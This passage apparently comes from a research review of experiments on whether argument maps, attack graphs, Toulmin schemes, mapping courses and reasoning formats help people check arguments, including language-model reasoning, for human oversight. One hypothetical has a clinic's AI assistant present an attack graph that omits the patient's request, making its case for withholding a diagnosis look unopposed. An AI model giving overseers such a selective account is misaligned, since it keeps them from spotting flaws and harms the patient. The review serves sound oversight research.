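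The comprehension test is closer to an overseer's job. Students read 12 claims from the argument about computers and judged whether each one supported or opposed the conclusion. Guessing would give an average score of 6. Text readers averaged 7.1 in the lecture hall and 7.4 alone, and map readers averaged 6.6 and 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. So students who had just spent ten minutes on a diagram designed to make these relations obvious did little better than guess. They may have been memorising instead of thinking, since they knew a test was coming, and they had only a single lecture to prepare them for reading maps. The task is also harder than it looks, because a claim that defeats an objection supports the conclusion. But someone who can't tell which side a claim is on is unlikely to notice when it fails to support that side.

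In the third experiment, 136 students worked on a text about the right to bear arms. One group copied 12 missing claims into the blank boxes of a map, another copied them into the blank lines of an indented outline, and a third took notes on an empty page. On a recall test scored out of 24, the note-takers averaged 4.8, the outline group 7.8 and the map group 9.4. After adjusting for verbal and spatial ability, Dwyer and colleagues found no significant difference between maps and outlines, and they suggest that the hierarchy may matter more than the spatial layout. If so, a proof sketch, which is also an ordered list, might offer much of what a map does. But the map group averaged 1.6 points more than the outline group, which is over half the 3-point gap between outlines and notes, so maps and outlines may not be equally effective.

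Remembering an argument is also different from seeing what follows from it. *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* reports experiments with puzzles that combine two clues. For example, one clue might be that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and the other that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. It follows that either Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. People find this hard to work out. In the preliminary study, diagrams that used icons for inclusive and exclusive "or" made no difference. The main experiment used diagrams that showed the alternative possibilities more explicitly. An argument map resembles the first kind of diagram, because it marks which claims belong together but doesn't lay out the situations in which they would all be true.

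### Graphs of who attacks whom

Computer scientists who study argument often use attack graphs, which are sparser than argument maps. In these graphs, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each node is a whole argument and each arrow means that one argument attacks another. Researchers have proposed principles for ranking the arguments from the arrows alone. Under void precedence, an unattacked argument is stronger than any attacked one. Under anonymity, two sets of arguments with the same pattern of arrows should get the same ranking, whatever they are about.

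Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested whether people follow such principles. The participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation theory. They all took a short tutorial, with graphs, on arguments and attacks, and then rated the strength of each argument in 16 small sets. One group saw the text and the graph for each set, and the other saw only the text. The body of the paper gives the group sizes as 57 with the graph and 41 without, but the tables swap them. The sizes in the body must be right, because the 68.4% reported for the graph group is 39 out of 57 and doesn't match any whole number out of 41.

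One set of arguments was about tennis. John thinks a match should end when a player has won three sets, and Pierre thinks two. Gerhard says playing to three sets in every tournament would exhaust the players. Ichiro says the players' association should give young players more money. In the graph, John's and Pierre's arguments attack each other, Gerhard's attacks John's, and nothing attacks Gerhard's or Ichiro's. Void precedence therefore ranks Gerhard's and Ichiro's arguments above the other two. In the graph group, 68% of participants rated them that way, compared with 42% in the text group.

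The other sets gave similar results. Average compliance with void precedence was 73% with the graph and 47% without it. For anonymity across different topics, it was 64% with the graph and 25% without it. The graph group did better on all 44 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on 27 of them.

These effects are large, but the comparison was not quite fair. The right answer depended on which arguments attacked which, and only the graph group could see the attacks the experimenters intended. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two formats were not informationally equivalent. A text reader who saw the conflicts differently could apply void precedence perfectly and still get the wrong ranking. People do sometimes see conflicts differently. In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, people who drew the attacks themselves mostly agreed with the researchers, but in a more complex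 case they tended to draw a mutual attack where the researchers had intended a one-way attack.

Following these principles can also be a poor way to judge an argument. Ichiro's proposal outranks John's and Pierre's only because nobody in the example disagrees with it. Vesic and colleagues also tested maximality, the principle that every unattacked argument should get the top rating. They suspect that it is too strong, because people sensibly draw on what they already know. Suppose the clinic's assistant produces an attack graph that contains only its argument for silence. Because the graph leaves out the patient's request, nothing attacks the argument, and an overseer who followed maximality would rate it "very strong". When a graph omits a relevant consideration, a high compliance score could therefore mean that people catch fewer flaws.

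### The failure to replicate

Two years later, an overlapping team ran a much larger, preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their hypotheses and sampling plan in advance. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people online, mostly in Britain. Each person rated three arguments, with or without a graph. Half of the design used a neutral text:

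- A: It isn't going to rain today.
- B: But look at the clouds. It will rain.
- C: Those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

C attacks B and B attacks A. The main principle the researchers tested was reinstatement, in which C restores A by defeating B, so people should rate A above B, and C at least as high as A. The other text was about whether natural water is healthier than water made in a laboratory, and they expected a common preference for natural things to distort people's ratings.

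The graph made no significant difference. Depending on the group, 10.3% to 16.5% of participants complied with reinstatement and 44.4% to 69.8% with void precedence. Average ratings were almost identical with and without the graph. On the rain text, C averaged 4.14 out of 5 without it and 4.12 with it. On the water text, where Petrović and colleagues had expected the graph to help most, C averaged 3.67 without it and 3.57 with it.

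The low compliance with reinstatement is weak evidence of how well people reason. A is asserted without a reason, while B and C each come with one, and people on average rated A the weakest of the three. That rating is sensible if they took "strength" to mean how well each argument supports its claim. Void precedence is the better comparison because both teams tested it.

A fault in the questionnaire left two of the four groups with only 116 and 133 people, while the other two had about 400 each. This reduced the experiment's statistical power but can't explain why its result conflicts with that of Vesic and colleagues. They had found a 26-point effect of the graph on void precedence, and by a rough calculation, this experiment still had an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

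The tutorial is a better explanation, and the one Petrović and colleagues suggest. Their participants had no instruction, saw one example and finished in 100 seconds on average. People who have never seen an attack graph may not know what its arrows mean for the ratings. The rain text also reads like a short conversation in which "but" already marks the attack, so the graph gave readers little new information.

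The tutorial may have taught people what the experimenters wanted, though. Someone who has just learned that an arrow means an attack can guess that attacked arguments should be rated weaker. Only the graph group saw arrows, so only that group could use this cue. Running the 2022 tasks with and without the tutorial, and adding a group that reads the attacks as sentences ("Gerhard's argument attacks John's"), would help separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that an unfamiliar graph doesn't help people who haven't learned to use it, which would include most doctors and nurses.

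### A box for what is missing

An attack graph shows only the objections that somebody has already thought of. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, from 1958, has a labelled place for exceptions even if the argument doesn't mention any. It divides an argument into six parts:

| Part | What it is | Toulmin's example | The clinic's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Harry is a British citizen. | The clinic should not disclose the diagnosis. |
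| Grounds | The evidence for it | He was born in Bermuda. | Disclosure would severely distress the patient. |
| Warrant | The rule that links the two | People born in Bermuda are generally British citizens. | Doctors should not harm their patients. |
| Backing | Support for the rule | Statutes on nationality | (none given) |
| Qualifier | How strongly the claim holds | Presumably | (none given) |
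| Rebuttal | Circumstances that would defeat it | Unless his parents were foreigners or he has become an American | (none given) |

The patient's request to be told would go in the last cell, so in principle the scheme deals with the kind of flaw that the other formats handle worst. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of sorts of whether the scheme would help intelligence analysts. The work was done at MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the government.

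Twenty-two employees with an interest in intelligence analysis each read one of two articles. One argued that better health care in the United States can also be cheaper, and the other that the Saudi monarchy would not survive ten years. The researchers had edited both to look reasonable but have serious flaws, and neither included any rebuttals. Participants rated how sound the argument was on a five-point scale, worked through a six-page tutorial, recast the article in Toulmin's six parts and rated it again. The recasting took 44 minutes on average.

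The average soundness rating fell by 0.6 points for the health article and rose by a negligible 0.2 for the Saudi article. The fall was barely significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.09. Cheikes and colleagues suggest that the scheme may help most with badly organised arguments, because the health article fitted the scheme less well than the Saudi article, which they had written to fit it. That is possible, but with twelve readers of one article and ten of the other, the difference could also be noise.

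The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened if people had just spent another 44 minutes with the article. Both articles were badly argued, so lower ratings could mean either that readers had found the flaws or that they had become more suspicious in general.

The participants also disagreed about what the arguments were. The ten who recast the Saudi article produced versions with 1 to 22 grounds and 98 to 1,205 words, even though the researchers had made that article easy to recast. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) likewise warns, from past experience, that different analysts may reconstruct the same text differently. If an experiment uses only one map of each argument, its results therefore depend as much on the particular map as on the use of maps in general.

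The Saudi article contained no rebuttals, but nine of the ten participants listed at least one in the rebuttal box, and one person listed nine. Perhaps they thought of the missing objections themselves, as an overseer should. But the instructions were to write down what the article offered, so they may have given it credit for caution it didn't show. In that case, the box would have hidden the omission. The report gives only the counts, so we can't tell which happened.

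In a second part of the experiment, 20 of the participants received someone else's structured version of the article they hadn't read. This is closer to the position of an overseer, who would usually read a structure that someone or something else had made. The participants rated the argument from the structure alone, then read the article and rated it again. The two ratings were about the same for the Saudi article, but they rated the health argument 1.2 points less sound in Toulmin's format than in the original prose.

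The structure may have exposed the article's weaknesses, or it may have made the argument look worse than it was. Cheikes and colleagues favour the second explanation, because people who found a structure hard to understand also tended to rate its argument lower. But a format can be unpleasant and still useful. On logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that argument maps led to better decisions than text, even though people found the maps more demanding and less satisfying. To tell which explanation is right for the health article, Cheikes and colleagues would have had to ask participants what was wrong with it.

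### An unwelcome conclusion

The experiment most relevant to moral arguments is a small pilot about a border wall. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma adapted an essay by Hrishikesh Joshi called "There's no moral difference between a wall and a migrant visa". They expected most of their online participants to be liberals who opposed a wall between the United States and Mexico, and they wanted to see how people treat an argument for a conclusion they dislike. They theorized that prose is so hard to follow that readers replace the author's argument with a simpler one shaped by their own prejudices.

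Participants read the argument either as prose or as a map with the same content. They expected a comprehension quiz that would determine their bonus pay. Opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did when they read it as prose, but this difference disappeared among map readers. Opponents who read the map rated the argument about 0.6 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.1.

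This might only mean that diagrams look clever. To check, Cullen and Sharma shuffled the claims around the map so that it looked much like the original but no longer contained an argument. Opponents rated the jumbled map 3.6 for intelligence and supporters rated it 4.8, a gap similar to the one for prose. The jumbled map did not differ significantly from prose on any measure.

The jumbled map is a clever control, and it counts against the worry that any tidy diagram makes an argument more convincing, but it doesn't rule that out. The pilot report doesn't directly compare the jumbled map with the real one, and the jumble's appearance might have impressed readers while its incoherence annoyed them, so that the two effects cancelled out. An overseer is also unlikely to see a jumbled map, because a language model that reasons badly can still draw an orderly map of its bad reasoning.

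Diagrams can also influence readers through their design. Van Amelsvoort and Maes (2016), in *Show me your opinion. Perceptual cues in creating and reading argument diagrams*, had students diagram the arguments for and against a proposal in a way that made their own position clear. Other people then tried to identify that position from versions with the text, the graphic cues or the colour removed. They did best with text and graphic cues together, but the graphic cues alone seemed to matter a great deal. A map's author could therefore favour one side without changing the text. Cullen and Sharma's jumbled map can't rule out this influence, because shuffling the boxes changes the layout as well as the logic.

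Opponents who read the real map also moved slightly towards supporting the wall, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 for those who read prose. The confidence interval for the difference between the formats just reaches zero. Cullen and Sharma measured several attitudes and also split people by how reflective they were, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. Among less reflective opponents, for example, map readers thought supporters of the wall less morally bad than prose readers did, but more reflective opponents showed no such effect.

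If these effects are real, whether they are good depends on whether the argument is sound. If it is, the map helped opponents give it a fair hearing, which for an overseer would mean fewer false alarms. If it has a serious flaw, the map made a bad argument more persuasive to the people most likely to object. Cullen and Sharma didn't deliberately add a flaw or include a better argument for comparison, so the ratings are consistent with both possibilities.

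An experimenter could use the same materials to test which explanation is right by adding a flaw to one step of the argument, such as the comparison between walls and visas, and showing the original and flawed versions in both formats. If maps make people fairer, opponents should rate only the original higher as a map than as prose. If maps make arguments more persuasive, opponents should rate both versions higher as maps.

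### Weak designs and a missing result

These experiments have long had weaknesses. In *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues examined tests of four computer programs that people use to build their own argument diagrams. They checked, among other things, whether each test had a control group, assigned people to groups at random and used consistent measures.

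Few of the tests met the standard for a fair comparison. In a test of one program, Convince Me, users' beliefs fitted their arguments better than those of people who worked on paper. But the test had only 20 participants, with no mention in the paper of whether they were assigned at random. In a test of another program, Questmap, law students chose whether to use the software, and those who did scored slightly higher on a practice exam, but the difference wasn't significant. In the one experiment that clearly met the standard, 60 students used a program called Belvedere to organise evidence about a scientific puzzle as a table, a graph or plain text. The table group did best and the graph group did a little better than the text group, but none of the differences were significant.

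Van den Braak and colleagues still think it is reasonable to assume that such tools help, because most of the results point the same way. That agreement would be more reassuring if the studies had different weaknesses. If several of them compare enthusiastic volunteers with everyone else, or come from researchers testing their own software, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the studies also tested skills that people had practised by drawing diagrams. This is relevant to courses in argument mapping, but reading a diagram that somebody else has drawn is a different task.

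The reading experiments by Dwyer, Vesic, Petrović and their colleagues avoid the most basic of these faults because each had a randomly assigned comparison group. Their weakness is in what they measured. Van den Braak and colleagues complained that there was no accepted measure of reasoning skill, and researchers have used recall, compliance and ratings instead.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that they were running a series of controlled laboratory experiments. Beginners would learn to analyse arguments from either diagrams or prose examples. They would then read short texts and answer multiple-choice questions about the logical structure of each, with the help of either a diagram or a matching verbal description. This would be a better comparison than the one in Belgrade because the prose group would have the same information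 about the argument's structure as the diagram group, which the text readers in Belgrade did not.

Searches up to December 2026 found no published results from those experiments. This is weak evidence that the diagrams made little difference, because disappointing results often go unpublished, but researchers also abandon projects for many other reasons. Even a clear success would have shown only that diagrams help people see how an argument fits together. The students who studied a diagram of the clinic's argument might identify every premise and link and still not question the premise that doctors should never do harm.

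## Whether training in argument mapping makes better critics

The reading experiments gave people a finished diagram. Teachers of argument mapping instead have students draw the maps, hoping that the students will then read any argument more critically, even one in plain prose. An overseer who had learned to do this wouldn't need the AI system to supply a map.

But a mapping course also includes practice, feedback and a keen teacher, and students may improve for those reasons alone. The most useful comparisons are therefore the few in which another group gets everything except the diagrams.

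### A semester at Princeton

The most impressive results come from a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton, which Cullen and colleagues ran seven times between 2013 and 2017 with 15 students each time. In weekly three-hour classes, groups of two or three mapped arguments from philosophy papers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" and Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die", with help from three instructors. Students also mapped new texts every week, revised their maps after comments and received detailed written feedback. They often left out important assumptions or treated premises that depend on each other as separate reasons. An overseer could easily make the same mistakes when reading an AI system's advice.

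At the start and end of the semester, the 105 seminar students and 56 other first-years answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For each question, students read a short argument and, for example, identify an assumption or a flaw in it. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the others got 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues note that the seminar students' gain is roughly the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 law school.

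The reported difference between the groups is d = 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. This d (Cohen's d, not the d′ of signal detection) is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The 0.71 uses the standard deviation of students' improvements, about 2.9 questions. Comparisons between courses usually use the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which was 4.1 questions and makes the seminar's advantage about 0.5. The seminar students had also started slightly lower, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduces the advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or about 0.37 on the same scale, which is still a real gain but much smaller than 0.71 suggests.

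Cullen and colleagues also compared essays on the same topics by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. The grader didn't know who wrote each essay or what the study was testing. On nine-point scales, the seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments, and the lecture essays averaged 5.8. Across all three scales, the seminar's advantage was d = 0.87, but the interval is wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few essays. The scales measured how well students understood and presented arguments, so a student could score well without finding a flaw in any argument.

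Princeton's enrolment rules made random assignment impossible, so the researchers mainly recruited controls who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place. This is better than comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, but the controls may still have had less reason to try hard on the second test. They also had no equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching.

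### Pooled gains and a doubtful test

Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, combined 52 studies of how much university students' critical thinking improves. The figures are average gains over one semester, in standard deviations of the test scores:

| Type of course | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither philosophy nor critical thinking | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
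| Philosophy without critical thinking lessons | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, no mapping | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in another department | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Critical thinking with any argument mapping | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Critical thinking with lots of mapping practice | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

(The courses with lots of practice also count towards the figure for any mapping.)

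van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, found much the same. Across 26 studies of mapping courses, many of them unpublished, students gained about 0.7, and in the 15 most intensive studies they gained 0.85. Students improve by about 0.11 over a semester anyway, so he credits mapping courses with around 0.6. For critical thinking teaching in general, he cites an average of 0.34 from a 2008 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, whose 2015 update put it at 0.30. On these figures, mapping courses do about twice as well as the average course.

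However, the mapping courses had different students and teachers from the other courses, and often a different test. Enthusiasm could also account for some of the difference. Van Gelder helped devise the best-known mapping method and supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis. He has acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps.

Many of the studies rely on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. Cullen and colleagues criticize the test because its questions don't measure one consistent thing, the meaning of its scores is unclear, and its two versions are not equivalent, though they share some identical or trivially altered questions. When students in other studies took both this test and LSAT questions, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large.

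Nobody knows exactly why. Random noise in the California test can't explain this, because noise widens the spread of scores, which makes a gain look smaller in standard deviations. Seeing the same questions twice could raise scores, but it should do so for students on any course. Perhaps the California test resembles the exercises in critical thinking courses. If so, the LSAT is a better guide to how an overseer would cope with an unfamiliar argument, and the typical gain from a mapping course is much smaller than 0.7 standard deviations.

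van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, is harsher about the tests. Most of those designed for critical thinking fall short of professional standards, and even a reliable one may only be measuring intelligence or careful reading. van der Brugge, who also worked on the Princeton study, reviewed a project in Melbourne that combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques in 2011 and 2012. The project hoped for dramatic improvements but got mixed results.

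van der Brugge still thinks that mapping has the clearest evidence of any method, but concludes that it probably works as a medium for teaching. For example, a student's map lets a teacher see which premise the student has misplaced, which is hard to tell from an essay. An overseer reading alone, with no teacher to look at the map, would miss out on that benefit.

### Maps against outlines

The best attempt to isolate the effect of the diagrams is a small trial in Galway, which Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011) describe in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*. First-year psychology students took a critical thinking course of six weekly two-hour classes. One group used argument maps and another used indented outlines. Both heard the same recorded lectures, and their slides and handouts differed only in showing maps or outlines.

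The researchers randomly assigned the 101 students who signed up to one of these two groups. Another 33, who were interested but had timetable clashes, got no training. Of these 134 students, only 81 took the final test. Dwyer and colleagues give these average scores on the California test after the course, with the scores from before it in brackets:

| Part of the test | Mapping | Outlining | No training |
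|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 51% (48%) | 50% (44%) | 43% (41%) |
| Analysis | 67% (55%) | 72% (49%) | 58% (45%) |
| Evaluation | 45% (46%) | 41% (41%) | 34% (36%) |
| Inference | 47% (44%) | 46% (40%) | 43% (41%) |

(The students took different versions of the test before and after, so a small fall doesn't mean that they got worse.)

Students who used maps did not differ significantly from those who used outlines on any part of the test. Only about 27 students remained in each group by the end, so the true difference could be as large as half a standard deviation in either direction. The trial gives no evidence that mapping teaches more than careful outlining, though it doesn't show that the two are equally good. Practice in writing proof sketches, which resemble outlines, might work as well as mapping.

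Evaluation is the part of the test closest to an overseer's job, and half of the course was about it. Dwyer and colleagues report in the published chapter that the mapping group did better at evaluation than the untrained group, but its lead was ten points before the course and eleven after. Dwyer analysed the same 81 students in his doctoral thesis and found no significant difference in evaluation among the three groups.

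A second trial has a similar problem. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) compared 43 students who took an online mapping course with 31 who took no course, using a different test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. The mapping students scored higher overall, but both groups improved by almost the same amount, the mapping students from 96.4 to 108.4 and the others from 87.6 to 98.6. The course seemed to help on one of the five subscales, argument analysis, where the mapping students gained 1.6 points while the others lost 1.0. That subscale is probably the most relevant to an overseer, so the result deserves a larger trial.

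In *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015) measured how well people reason about problems with no certain answer, which include many moral problems. The control group improved significantly at this too.

Supporters of mapping can argue that disappointing trials gave students too little practice. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) complained that outsiders who test the Melbourne method usually leave out a crucial ingredient, and he said the most important one is lots of practice. The Galway trial provided only twelve hours. Feedback also seems to matter. Dwyer and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Butchart and others in which students gained 0.45 standard deviations with software that marked their maps as correct or incorrect, but only 0.22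 without that feedback.

This is a fair defence of the courses, but it weakens the case for the diagrams. If practice and feedback produce most of the gains, students might gain as much from practising on outlines with the same feedback. More mapping exercises may not always help either. In the online course, students who completed at least half of the exercises did not score significantly higher overall than those who completed fewer, although the groups were small and students chose how many to do.

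More recent research has not settled the question. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found through searches in February 2024. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The most common measures were achievement tests, students' own maps and essays.

### What training could offer an overseer

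The Princeton seminar required at least ten hours of practice a week, including classes, or about 120 hours in total. Its students got about two more LSAT questions right than the controls did, or one and a half after adjustment. Few hospitals would release a nurse for 120 hours. A 12-hour course like the one in Galway is more realistic, but the Galway course had no clear effect on overall scores. Mapping courses also need instructors who can give good feedback, and van Gelder says they are scarce.

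None of these trials tested exactly what an overseer has to do, which is to read someone else's finished argument without knowing whether it has a flaw. Some LSAT questions come close, but when a question asks for the flaw, the reader already knows there is one and can choose from a list of possible answers. Such questions therefore can't measure false alarms, or whether the reader would have noticed the flaw unprompted. Cullen and colleagues also report only total scores, so the seminar students may have improved mainly on other kinds of question.

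The University of Melbourne's *Evaluating Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis* describes training that is closer to an overseer's job, because it teaches people to assess analysts' reasoning. One participant called it "challenging but GREAT", but that doesn't show that the training made people better at finding flaws.

Skill with logical puzzles may not carry over to ethics either. Álvarez Ortiz describes a study from the 1970s in which students on an ethics course improved on a test of moral judgement but not on a test of critical thinking, while students on a formal logic course did the opposite. Neither test asked students to find flaws in moral arguments. The Princeton students might have been suited to such a test, since they had practised on papers about abortion and killing. Researchers would also need a group that had spent as long outlining the same papers without maps, to find out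 whether the maps themselves helped.

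## Experiments on checking language-model reasoning in different formats

Most overseers will never take a course in argument mapping and will read an AI system's reasoning in whatever format its developers chose, so it matters which format helps untrained readers most. In two experiments, students looked for planted errors in a language model's reasoning, and the results seem to conflict. Students in one study caught more errors with a graph than with plain text, but those in the other did better with plain steps than with several more elaborate formats. Both studies used problems with checkable answers, which moral questions rarely have.

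### Graphs for school arithmetic

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check solutions to grade-school arithmetic word problems. Each student used one of four formats, all showing the same underlying steps.

| Format | What students saw | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time |
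|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Steps in sentences on a static page | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | The steps in sentences, one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like steps | A line of simple code for each step | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | Quantities in boxes, joined by arrows | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on verdicts and on finding the wrong step, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from each other. No format was significantly faster than plain text. (The paper prints the same statistic, H = 13.12, for its overall tests of verdicts, localisation and time, which can hardly be right for all three. The tests of each format against plain text have their own figures, so the main results don't depend on it.)

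The mix of solutions is a bigger problem. The pool held 450 flawed solutions and 50 correct ones, and each student saw nine flawed and one correct. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. The verdict scores therefore mostly measure how often students caught flawed solutions. Each format had about 31 students, so its false-alarm rate (how often students called a correct solution wrong) is based on about 31 judgements. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate in a group that size could easily be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

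The averages imply that graph readers flagged between 84% and 95% of the flawed solutions, and plain-text readers between 71% and 82%, whatever their false-alarm rates were. So the graph readers caught more flaws. But if they also wrongly rejected 40% of the correct solutions, while plain-text readers rejected only 10%, the hit rates would be 88% and 72%, and d′ would be lower for the graph (1.45 against 1.86). At those rates, if half the solutions had been correct, plain-text readers would have judged 81% of all solutions correctly and graph readers 74%.

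The localisation scores make that explanation less likely, because being suspicious isn't enough to locate an error. The solutions had four to seven steps. If plain-text readers had guessed a step at random for every flaw they failed to locate, they would have gained at most 8 or 9 percentage points, but the graph readers were 19 points ahead. Hunches may be better than random guesses, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Something about the graph interface helped students find errors, though it may not have been the graph itself.

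### Six ways to write out a solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 students. Each student worked on school arithmetic, factual questions that draw on several passages, or puzzles in logic and symbols. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the solutions, using a different prompting method for each format. To see how the formats differ, imagine asking for the change from £20 after buying four pens at £3 each:

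| Format | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | £8. |
| Plain steps | The pens cost 4 × 3 = £12. The change is 20 − 12 = £8. |
| Self-Consistency | Several separate solutions, with a count of how many agree on £8. |
| Plan-and-Solve | Plan: find the total cost, then subtract it from £20. Solution: 4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8. |
| Least-to-Most | What do the pens cost? £12. Given that, what is the change? £8. |
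| Buffer of Thoughts | General template: change = payment − price × quantity. Here: 20 − 3 × 4 = 8. |

For the main test, the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and left others intact. These are the counts behind their percentages:

| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Good solutions wrongly flagged | Flaw located, when the student named a step | Votes for most helpful overall |
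|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Self-Consistency | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

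(The other five students saw no difference.)

Hit rates were between 92% and 96% in every format, so the case for plain steps depends on false alarms and localisation. The false-alarm result is very weak. Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most each produced three more false alarms than plain steps. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, shows that gaps at least that large would arise by chance about 42% and 24% of the time, respectively. The direct answer has a slightly higher d′ than plain steps (2.9 against 2.8) and Least-to-Most has the lowest (2.2), but each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.5.

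Lim and colleagues also counted the answer "I cannot determine" as a flag, so some of the false alarms and some of the hits may have come from students who couldn't tell.

The evidence for a localisation gap between plain steps and Plan-and-Solve is stronger. By the same test, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time, without correcting for the number of formats compared. However, the flawed solutions in these two formats came from only six problems, so one or two confusing errors could account for much of the gap. Answers to the follow-up question, which asked what kind of error it was, hint at this. None of the 12 students who located a Plan-and-Solve error classified it as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. Perhaps a mistake in the plan was repeated in the solution, and students who marked the second place got no credit.

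The researchers also planted errors unevenly across the formats. Arithmetic and logic problems had flawed versions in all six formats, but factual questions had them only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, where it was easier to change a fact cleanly. Comparing plain steps with Least-to-Most therefore partly compares different tasks. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain steps and Plan-and-Solve, because neither had flawed factual solutions.

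Finally, each student checked the same problem in all six formats, in random order, with some versions flawed and others correct. A student who had already read a correct version could catch a flawed one just by noticing that the two disagreed. That may be why hardly anyone missed an error in any format. An overseer who reads one argument for withholding a diagnosis has no correct version to compare it with.

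### Can both results be right?

Plain text is the only format that both studies tested, but they presented it differently. Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged fewer than four steps, laid out separately so that students could pick one. Zhou and colleagues presented longer solutions as paragraphs. The plain text that did so well in Lim and colleagues' study therefore already had some of the structure that Zhou and colleagues' plain text lacked.

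Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed, whereas Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, which also changed the wording, length and amount of detail, as they acknowledge. Lim and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how to prompt a model than about how to lay out an argument.

In the arithmetic study, the interface may have helped more than the structure. All three interactive formats put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution and gave each variable its own colour. Most also let students step backwards and forwards through the solution. Interactive text had these features without a graph, and it accounts for 7 of the graph's 12-point lead in correct verdicts and 13 of its 19-point lead in localisation. The graph may have added the rest, but its advantage over interactive text in verdicts could be due to chance.

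Highlighting alone is unlikely to explain the benefit. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) coloured the facts in a model's answer to match the same facts in the question. Highlights cut the average checking time from 62 seconds to 47 and helped people recognise correct answers, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones. Those participants were under time pressure, while the arithmetic students had no time limit, so highlights may do less harm when people have time to follow them. The side-by-side summary and the controls could also explain the benefit, but nobody has tested each feature separately.

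Another possibility is that graphs help and plans don't. A graph of a calculation shows which earlier result each number depends on. A plan mostly describes the steps to come, so readers have more to read and may still have to check every step. This would fit both Lim and colleagues' result with plans and Zhou and colleagues' result with graphs, but neither study tested both formats.

The best evidence on graphs alone is still Wang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which graphs helped with logic puzzles but not with visual ones. But readers could also open and close the graph's branches, so even this experiment did not test graphs without some interactivity.

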